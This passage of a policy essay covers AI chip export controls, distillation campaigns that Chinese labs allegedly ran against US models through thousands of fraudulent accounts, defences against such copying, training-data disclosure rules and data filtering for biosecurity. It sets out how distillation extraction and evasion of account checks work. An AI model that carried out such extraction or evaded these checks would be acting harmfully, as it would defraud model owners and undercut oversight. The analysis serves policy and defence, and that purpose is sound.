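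These licences covered sales, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), and BIS formally issued the rule three days later. Remote access to powerful AI chips now counts as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises the newsletter's reporting.

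Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. Part of their evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures for this trade. Some of these servers are ordinary machines that need no licence, but shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, the price of AI hardware.

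A cluster of 20,000 recent chips draws about 25 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to roughly 1.2 million chips. Even if each were only as fast as an A100, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at full speed. No single laboratory has all of these chips. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also comes from a firm that sells data about the chip market. If it is roughly right, the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not ended their access to it.

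### Whether chips still matter when data is short

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that export controls rest on the idea that larger training runs are the main way to improve models. If better algorithms or more data became the main way instead, restricting chips would achieve little. Caputo also expected a limit on pretraining to make chips easier to get, because leading companies would need fewer of them once larger runs stopped helping. Governments would then struggle to keep chips from anyone. Chinese developers could gain, because export controls would put them at less of a disadvantage.

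The same essay gives the main counter-argument, that companies with the most chips would keep their advantage. AI companies were reportedly already using earlier models to write reasoning examples for training new ones, so they could get more data by using more compute. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question.

Events since then have mostly supported the counter-argument, as companies are buying more chips than ever despite growing worries about data. The value of a chip advantage depends on how hard the missing examples are to produce. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 10,000 tokens in each attempt at a problem, which takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If it succeeds 2% of the time, a million correct solutions take about 10^24 FLOP, which many developers have enough computing power to perform. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, they take 2 × 10^26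 FLOP, more than many whole training runs. Chips therefore matter most for making data on problems a model can rarely solve, which is the kind of new data a frontier developer needs.

Caputo's original argument is stronger in the other two cases. In the text-limited case, a lead in chips would lose its value, though only gradually. In the private-data case, a chip advantage cannot supply the missing records. China has its own law firms, factories and hospitals, and American export rules do not affect a Chinese developer's access to their records. Chips would still help a developer in either country turn a small collection of records into a large training set.

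The rental rule may have to address data generation directly. Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Generating synthetic data means running a model, so officials who watched only for training runs abroad would miss it.

### How distillation works

A developer that lacks data can also get it from a stronger model. It chooses an ability it wants, such as fixing bugs in software, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends these to the stronger model through a paid service and saves the replies. It checks the replies, for example by running any code they contain, and discards the poor ones. It then fine-tunes its own model on the remaining pairs of prompts and replies, as it would on examples written by experts, until that model responds to similar prompts much as the stronger model would.

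Replies are more useful if they include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace shows how to reach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes other uses of the stronger model, such as grading the attempts of a developer's own model or writing tasks for that model to practise on.

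AI companies regularly distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Distillation becomes contentious when a developer uses it to copy a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

Copying is cheap because the copier pays only for the answers, while the stronger model's owner has already paid for the experts, environments and failed experiments needed to build it. Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 expert-made examples used to train the database model SkyRL-SQL would have cost about $100 each. If a stronger model could write an equally good example in 20,000 tokens, at $20 per million tokens, each example would cost 40 cents and the whole set $240.

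Distillation saves compute as well. A stronger model needs far fewer attempts to solve a hard problem correctly, and those attempts run on its owner's chips. A developer that cannot legally buy the best chips can therefore get some of their benefit by buying the stronger model's answers.

This weakens one of the main differences between private data and public text. A laboratory can keep its expert tasks on its own servers, but once it sells access to a model trained on them, customers can collect part of what the model learned. A second model trained on the outputs they collect learns only what their prompts draw out, including the first model's mistakes. The original records, such as a hospital's files, stay with their owner.

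Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale copying also takes advanced chips, is only partly true. The copying itself needs few chips. In February 2026 the company reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models. At an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 32 billion tokens. Training a trillion-parameter model on them once would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run. The developer needs many more chips to pretrain a base model that can learn from the answers, and to continue with reinforcement learning afterwards.

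### What American companies and agencies allege

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had identified the three companies through network addresses, account records and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours.

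In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). SCSP, an American think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that this campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 12.1 million to DeepSeek, according to International Business Times' *DeepSeek And Alibaba Are Closing The AI Gap* (2026).

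That month, three US government agencies supported the accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

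Outsiders have not verified the companies' counts, as SCSP notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the firms they accuse. Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training data, since the agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software work. The advisory also contains an error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in early 2025. Still, two companies and three agencies describe the same pattern, and Anthropic gives specific evidence for its attributions. Large-scale copying probably took place, but it is much less clear how far the Chinese models depend on it.

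The accused companies have said little in public. None of the first three had responded to the February allegations when TechInformed reported them, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

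Some American companies also object to a crackdown. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions (Caixin Global, 2026). Several of them have a commercial interest in open models. Meta released one in August and drew attention to its use of distillation in training.

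American AI companies have lobbied the government instead of suing. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case. Fortune (2026) reports that wrongdoing is hard to separate from standard industry practice, and Anthropic has itself paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The White House responded on 5 June with a memorandum that requires agencies to work with companies to protect their models from malicious distillation.

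### Whether copying explains how fast rivals catch up

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, are only months behind the best closed ones. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

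Dwarkesh Patel infers from followers' short lag that data is the main driver of progress. He argues that followers can distil data from a public service, but not training tricks or small improvements to a model's design. If these accounted for most progress, followers would take longer to catch up.

This inference depends on techniques being hard to copy by any route. Published papers reveal them, even though distillation does not. Hoffmann's team published its method for balancing model size against the amount of training text, and several developers of open models publish long technical reports. Researchers also change jobs, and Caputo expected some to leave the leading companies and start their own. Followers learn even from product launches. Once OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce o1, other laboratories knew the approach was worth the compute.

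Followers can also buy data. Vendors charge much more for exclusive access to an environment, so without exclusivity they can presumably sell the same environment to a rival. Catching up by buying data would support Patel's view that data drives progress, but it would not involve copying anyone's model.

Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve data. In their model, the leader's spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year while a small developer's budget stays fixed, and both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. By their formula, the leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years. After that, the leader gains less and less from extra compute, and the small developer catches up. Because both benefit equally from better methods, the model in effect assumes that methods spread freely, which Patel denies. The evidence is mixed. Scores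 of AI models sold at a similar low price have moved towards the best scores, but the data on training was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

Distillation alone also has trouble explaining the timing of the catch-up. SCSP tracks the best American and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The American agencies date the copying from late 2024, so most of the narrowing happened before then, and the gap grew over the following year. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without the later copying.

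Distillation probably shortens the lag, particularly for skills such as coding, where developers can check a reply before training on it. Nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the catching up. A better test would be to watch a company that stops selling its best model or starts hiding its reasoning traces. If Patel is right, its lead should grow in the abilities that rivals can no longer copy from its outputs.

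### Comparing measures against copying

Companies and governments have several ways to make copying harder, and most of them also affect people who are not copying anything.

| Measure | Effect on copying | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities | Blocks accounts in false names, but is weaker against resellers | Slower access and less privacy, especially for students and small firms |
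| Limiting and monitoring use | Slows bulk collection | Heavy legitimate users run into limits |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Removes the most instructive part of a reply | Users and researchers cannot inspect the reasoning |
| Altering suspicious replies | Makes the copied data less useful | Wrongly suspected customers get worse answers without knowing |
| Contract terms | Gives a reason to close accounts or sue | Researchers may be unable to train models on the outputs |
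| Sanctions | Raise costs for named companies | Retaliation and lost business for companies that trade with them |

Simple usage limits would not work well against the alleged campaigns, which spread their queries across many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba average about 1,150 per account over six weeks, or roughly 26 a day. A programmer who uses an AI assistant at work could easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would frustrate many paying customers. Companies do better to look for large numbers of accounts that send similar requests, and Anthropic says it has built tools for this. The American agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, since one company sees only its own part of a campaign.

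Identity checks have a more obvious drawback. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because people used these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. But these users are also the least able to pay for a business contract or wait for approval. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for more evidence only when an account, or a group of linked accounts, reaches a high volume of use. Even then, as Martindale points out, account checks cannot stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations with a model from a third party.

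Hiding reasoning traces protects the most valuable part of a reply, but a copier can still use the final answers as training examples or as grades for its own model's outputs. A copier may also try to reconstruct the traces, as Anthropic says Moonshot tried to do with Claude's in a later phase of its campaign. Hiding traces is also a considerable loss for researchers, because visible traces can help them see why a model made a mistake or whether it planned to deceive its user. A company could give only vetted researchers access to the traces, though the vetting would favour established institutions.

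The most troubling recommendation from the American agencies is to alter replies subtly when a company suspects copying. Suppose a service has 10 million genuine accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one genuine account in 1,000. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 genuine ones, so nearly a third of the people receiving altered answers would be innocent. A student might lose some marks, but a subtly wrong answer could do real harm if the user were working on medical software. If the company blocked accounts instead, their owners would at least know something was wrong and could appeal.

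Contract terms are easy to write but hard to enforce against a company in another country that used false names to get access. They work better against domestic firms and universities, which are more likely to obey them anyway. A clear legal definition of unauthorised distillation would help if it required deception or evasion of access restrictions. A ban on all training with another model's outputs would also prohibit ordinary research and much of the synthetic data that small developers rely on.

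Sanctions could deny American chips, cloud services or customers to named companies that contracts cannot reach. But China has already threatened to respond, and sanctions cannot remove an open-weight model from circulation once people have downloaded it. They would also punish a company based on evidence that its accusers largely control. A government that wanted to impose sanctions should first have independent experts examine the account records.

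Chip controls and limits on copying model outputs work best together where models can generate training data. A developer short of chips can partly compensate by copying another model's answers, and a developer that cannot copy needs chips to produce its own examples. If the measures against copying let too much through, a company can stop selling its best model to the public. That would protect its investment in data better than any of those measures, but it would also keep ordinary users and most outside researchers from using the model.

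## Requiring developers to disclose their training data

Measures against copying can slow a developer down, but they don't show a government which developers have trained on copied answers. A regulator also can't base a legal duty on the size or type of a dataset it knows nothing about. The European Union and California already require developers to publish some information about their training data, but lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for authors, publishers and consumers. A regulator trying to judge what a model can do would need different information.

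### The rules in force

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers have to fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). For text, they tick one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. They then answer questions about their sources:

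- **Public datasets.** Developers name any dataset that supplied more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Crawled pages.** They name their crawlers and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. Small companies can list fewer.
- **Private data from others.** They state whether they have licences from rights holders and describe other private collections in general terms.
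- **User data.** They describe which of their products collected it.
- **Synthetic data.** They name the models on the market that generated it and give some information about any others.
- **Everything else.** They describe, for example, examples that people labelled on commission.

California's equivalent is AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether it used synthetic data, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data.

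Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used for training. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt's *ai training* page that developers could not comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. He also expects the burden to favour the largest companies.

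Large developers were slow to follow the EU rule. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. They scored five documents from other developers using 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, got 93% for transparency. A document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model got 33%, partly because whole sections were missing.

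The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Most of the large companies had published a summary of their training data by then. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) gave the summaries average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The review found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

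The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people to read the replies. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Regulators also have more urgent matters than training data to deal with. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

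### What a published summary reveals

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) illustrates what developers now publish. It is dated 29 July, three months after the model reached the EU market and four days before enforcement began. OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot, which collected pages from about 2018 to December 2025. It described categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" instead of listing domains.

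OpenAI also disclosed that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It generated synthetic data with its own models, including GPT-5.4, and with specialised models, some from other companies. It did this partly to add material where "specialized training data is comparatively scarce". It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

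A regulator could learn from this that a leading developer fills gaps in public text with model-written data, user data and expert work. It could reasonably guess that GPT-5.5 would be better at office tasks than its predecessor. But it could not learn how many tokens the models wrote, how many expert tasks OpenAI bought, which professions those tasks covered, or whether the data included detailed material on pathogens or hacking.

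The size bands are almost useless for judging a model's ability. Kieran Maynard, who compared the filings on a personal blog, found GPT-5.5 in the same top band as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Training once on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model of that size and 6 × 10^25 FLOP for one with a trillion parameters. Two models in the same band can therefore differ more than 300-fold in training compute even if they were trained on identical text.

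The template also omits information that would matter most if data were scarce. Developers do not have to report data as synthetic when they use AI to "clean or enrich" it. A developer might argue that this covers rewritten web pages, which made up most of the generated text in the training data for Arcee's Trinity model. Developers can also leave datasets that keep changing out of their size estimates, which might exclude some of the material from reinforcement learning. The Commission does not ask how developers select data to make a model more capable, although better selection probably accounts for much of the progress in small models since 2019.

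These gaps make sense given the rule's purpose. The AI Act's preamble says the aim is to help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights, and calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A novelist wants to know whether a company copied a particular website, and how many times the developer trained on the text doesn't affect her claim. Developers can also fairly argue that their exact data mixtures are trade secrets.

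### What a regulator of frontier models would need

A disclosure meant to track frontier development would ask mostly for quantities.

| Item | Why a regulator would want it | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens, and passes over them | Separates new text from repetition | One of three size bands |
| Tokens that models rewrote or wrote from scratch, and the compute used | Indicates how far compute is replacing human text | Whether the developer generated data, and of what type |
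| Teacher models and their size | Helps to trace copied abilities and estimate the compute for generating data | Names of models on the market, and some information on others |
| Purchased tasks and environments, by field | Reveals abilities that a compute count misses | A general description |
| Interaction data, by product and field | Identifies records that rivals lack | A description of the products |

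Suppose two developers each train a trillion-parameter model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. One uses 15 trillion tokens once, while the other uses 1.5 trillion tokens ten times. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, and both developers could honestly describe their data in similar words. A regulator would need the number of distinct tokens to know that the first model had ten times as much text to learn from.

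A series of such reports would also help show whether the text-limited, synthetic-data or private-data case holds in each field. Publishing the figures would reveal each developer's methods to competitors, so developers would have to submit most of the figures to a regulator in confidence.

### Marker strings

Hausenloy and colleagues propose several ways to get and use such information. In the simplest, people who publish potentially dangerous material would plant a random string of characters, which the paper calls a canary token, in each document. They would register the string with a regulator, who would pass it privately to developers. Developers would have to search their training data for registered strings and remove any document that contains one. The search would cost little, and it would produce few false alarms because a long random string almost never occurs by chance. Hausenloy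 and colleagues suggest starting here so that regulators can find out how much unauthorised material developers use before imposing heavier duties.

An auditor could also test a finished model. If the model can complete a string found in only one document, that document was almost certainly in its training data. But failure to complete the string proves little. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) explains that models memorise duplicated and unusual examples more readily than average ones. A publisher that wants a reliable test should therefore put the same string in many documents.

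Markers depend on developers' honesty, because anyone who wants the material can delete the strings. A leaked register would also help people find the most dangerous documents. Synthetic data may lack the markers, because a model that turns a web page into questions and answers is likely to keep the facts and drop the random string. Developers would therefore have to search for markers before rewriting text, and a developer that bought rewritten text from a vendor would probably find none.

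### Confidential dataset reports

Hausenloy's team would also require developers and data vendors to report their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a government auditor. The reports would cover the datasets' size, sources, composition and filtering, along with important changes in practice. Only companies that spent more than a set amount on frontier training would have to report.

The EU already has part of this system. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes the number of data points and how they obtained and selected the data, and the AI Office can demand this documentation. The AI Office may therefore be able to ask for much of the information in the table without a new law.

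Detailed numbers are useful partly because a regulator can check them against each other. Suppose a developer reports a trillion parameters and one pass over 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If cloud records show that the company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same months, it has to explain the other 1.1 × 10^26. That computation might have gone to experiments or reinforcement learning, or to training on data that the company left out of its report. Reports from data vendors would provide another check, since the sales they list should match the purchases that developers list.

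Auditors could not read all the data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, so auditors would have to search with software and read samples. The reports would also attract spies, because together they would describe how every leading developer builds its training data. A regulator that cannot protect the reports should ask for summary figures and inspect the rest at each company.

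### Security and identity checks

At about 4 bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens would fit on three large hard drives, which a thief could carry away. Hausenloy's team wants developers and vendors to protect datasets as carefully as model parameters, with access controls, encryption and security audits. Someone who stole a pretraining set could build a similar model, and a hostile developer could use stolen post-training data to improve a model it already has.

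A legal duty to secure training data would also cover the code that generates synthetic data. This is important because the prompts, filters and checks may take up far less space than the data they produce, and a thief with enough chips could use them to regenerate it. Leading developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard this material, so the duty would probably change more at small vendors, which may hold the same expert tasks as a large laboratory with a fraction of its security budget. Hausenloy's team concedes that there are few effective defences against people who extract training data by questioning the finished model.

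They also propose that vendors run identity checks like those banks use to prevent money laundering. A vendor would verify who its customers are, keep records of large or sensitive sales, and tell the government who had asked for certain datasets. These checks would cost established vendors such as Mercor fairly little, because they mostly sell to well-known companies.

Hausenloy's team suggests basing the threshold for the checks on the size and risk of the transaction, but small purchases can be important. A set of hacking tasks might cost no more than the expert examples used to train the database model SkyRL-SQL. For the most dangerous fields, it would be better to check every buyer. Even then, a developer could avoid the checks by buying through a front company, using a vendor in a country without such a rule, or hiring the experts directly.

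### Legal triggers based on data

Caputo suggests that data could trigger legal duties, as compute does now. Developers who planned to train on more than a set amount of data, or on certain sensitive kinds, would have to tell the government, and their models would undergo tests. A developer knows what data it has collected before training begins, so this trigger would apply earlier than one based on capability tests alone.

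Dataset size would be a poor basis for deciding which developers must disclose their training data. A threshold of 10 trillion distinct tokens would cover the hypothetical mid-sized company that bought 15 trillion tokens of another model's output. It would miss the large company that repeated 1.5 trillion old tokens, though this matters little because that company's model is unremarkable. It would also miss the small firm with a unique collection of hacking tasks, which is a serious omission. A developer just above the threshold could avoid disclosure by discarding its worst pages, which might improve its model.

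A trigger based on sensitive content would cover the small firm, if the firm reported honestly. But it is hard to define how much sensitive content should trigger disclosure. Ten thousand virology papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, which is 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set but half of a 200-million-token fine-tuning set. A threshold in tokens would probably cover every large model trained on the web, and a developer could get under a percentage threshold by adding ordinary text. A workable rule would probably apply to material in a listed field that a developer deliberately collected, bought or generated. Caputo's example, a model specialised for biological research through the choice of its data, is similar.

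Gupta and colleagues want regulators to go further and assess models and datasets together. They point out that UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of marking out objects in images, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence that size does not determine ability in a narrow task, but weaker evidence about the effect of data, because UniLSeg is specialised and the two models differ in design as well as training data.

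They argue that a model first needs enough parameters to become fluent in a type of output, such as English sentences or computer code. After that, better data improves its correctness more than extra size does. They propose plotting fluency against correctness for each task, so that developers could decide whether to shrink a risky model or remove part of its data. The method was still under development when they described it, and fluency and correctness are hard to measure separately. Their proposal for standard records of data provenance (where data came from, who held rights in it and how developers processed it) is more practical, because regulators could base reporting rules on it now.

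They also point out that training disclosures don't cover the documents a model consults when it answers a question, which can include documents that were not in its training data. A company could connect an ordinary model to a private library on a dangerous subject, and a complete report of the training data would not include that library. Regulating this would mean extending the rules from a few developers to the far larger number of organisations that use their models.

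### Checking a developer's claims

All of these disclosures rely on the developer's word unless a regulator can check them. A regulator could start with contracts, crawler logs and storage records. Employees can also help, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Records can show what data a company had, but not necessarily what it trained on. Memorisation tests on the finished model can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data, but can rarely prove that it wasn't.

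A stronger approach is to rerun part of the training. Hausenloy's team points to "proof of training data", an idea that Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used, in what order and with what random settings.
2. It gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
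3. After training, the regulator picks some of the intervals between saved copies. It starts from one copy, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next copy.
4. It also tests whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the text it has supposedly just trained on. If not, the developer probably used something else.

This method is better at detecting widespread cheating than a small addition. Suppose a regulator reruns 30 randomly chosen intervals out of 1,000. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 of the 1,000, the regulator has about a 96% chance of rerunning at least one of those. If the developer used it in only one, the chance is 3%. A small set of dangerous examples added in a short fine-tuning run is most likely to escape detection. The regulator could improve its odds by always rerunning the final stages and any interval in which the model changed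 unusually.

Rerunning parts of the training also takes a lot of compute. Thirty intervals from a 10^26 FLOP run take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 days on 10,000 A100 chips at full speed. Chips do not always reproduce a calculation exactly, so the regulator has to accept small differences, and a developer might use this allowance to hide a little extra training. The developer also has to let someone outside the company handle its model and data. Cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid that by letting a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but producing them currently takes far too much compute for a frontier run.

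Hausenloy and colleagues still called proof of training data an emerging mechanism in the June 2025 version of their paper. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires such proof. A developer that has not kept the necessary saved copies and data records cannot reconstruct them later, so a government that might want proof in a few years should require developers to keep them now.

### Data that developers generate themselves

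The main objection to these proposals, which Hausenloy's team concedes, is that regulators have no transaction to watch when developers generate data in-house. The team adds that a model may be able to write dangerous material before its developer trains it to refuse, and that its successor could then learn from that material. The interaction data a company records from its own users raises a similar problem.

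Vendor identity checks don't cover data that developers generate in-house, but they remain useful for expert tasks and environments, which even the richest developers still buy. Marker strings work less well, because a model would not normally reproduce a publisher's random string in the new text it writes. A trigger based on dataset size also becomes much less meaningful when a developer can produce extra tokens cheaply.

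Confidential reports can still work when developers generate their own training data, because the duty to report falls on the company that does the training. The reports must include the generated data, though, and the same condition applies to a trigger based on sensitive content. Security rules still help, since they cover generation code as well as finished datasets. Proof of training data is the best check in principle, because the regulator reruns the training on the data the developer used, regardless of who wrote it.

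Compute records can support these measures when the dataset is large. Generating 15 trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter teacher model would occupy 10,000 A100 chips for about 111 days, and a regulator that monitors data centres has a fair chance of noticing that much unexplained work. Generating 600 examples of 20,000 tokens each with the same model takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single A100 can do in less than a day. Compute records would not reveal a dataset that small, so regulators would have to rely on employees who report it and tests of the finished model.

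## Restricting data that gives models dangerous abilities

A set of 600 examples is small enough to escape most checks on training data. But a small set can also be easier to regulate if the examples are hard to make and few people have them. A government may be able to control access to a few collections of laboratory results on dangerous viruses, though it cannot control access to trillions of tokens of web text.

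### Why specialised data is easier to control

Unlike the public web, a specialised collection can be small and expensive to make. Researchers who study risky biological knowledge in AI models often use a set of 24,453 documents, with only about 150 million tokens. The documents and their test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), so few people would assemble their own.

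Such data can also matter a lot for one ability and very little for others. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Removing some families of viruses from the training data made the models worse mainly at those families. Training on the other viruses did not make up for the missing ones.

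A regulator could require developers to filter dangerous data out before training, or require whoever holds the data to restrict access to it. Experiments on filtering help in judging both measures, because a filtered model is roughly what a developer would get if it had never obtained the data.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien's team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their filter worked in stages:

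1. A language model read the 24,453 documents and listed their technical terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection.
3. The strict version of the filter threw away the rest, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last part of training to a small classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless.

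Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated subjects and common sense.

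Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, since a page about farming may contain only one sentence on vaccines. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous content and tried to keep biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

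These results are encouraging for factual knowledge, but they come from small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Hausenloy's team proposes making filtering compulsory, with government safety agencies setting the criteria and auditors checking that developers apply them.

### What it costs to restore the ability

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. To simulate an attack, O'Brien's team fine-tuned their filtered models on the biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers can usually undo those added safeguards within a few hundred steps.

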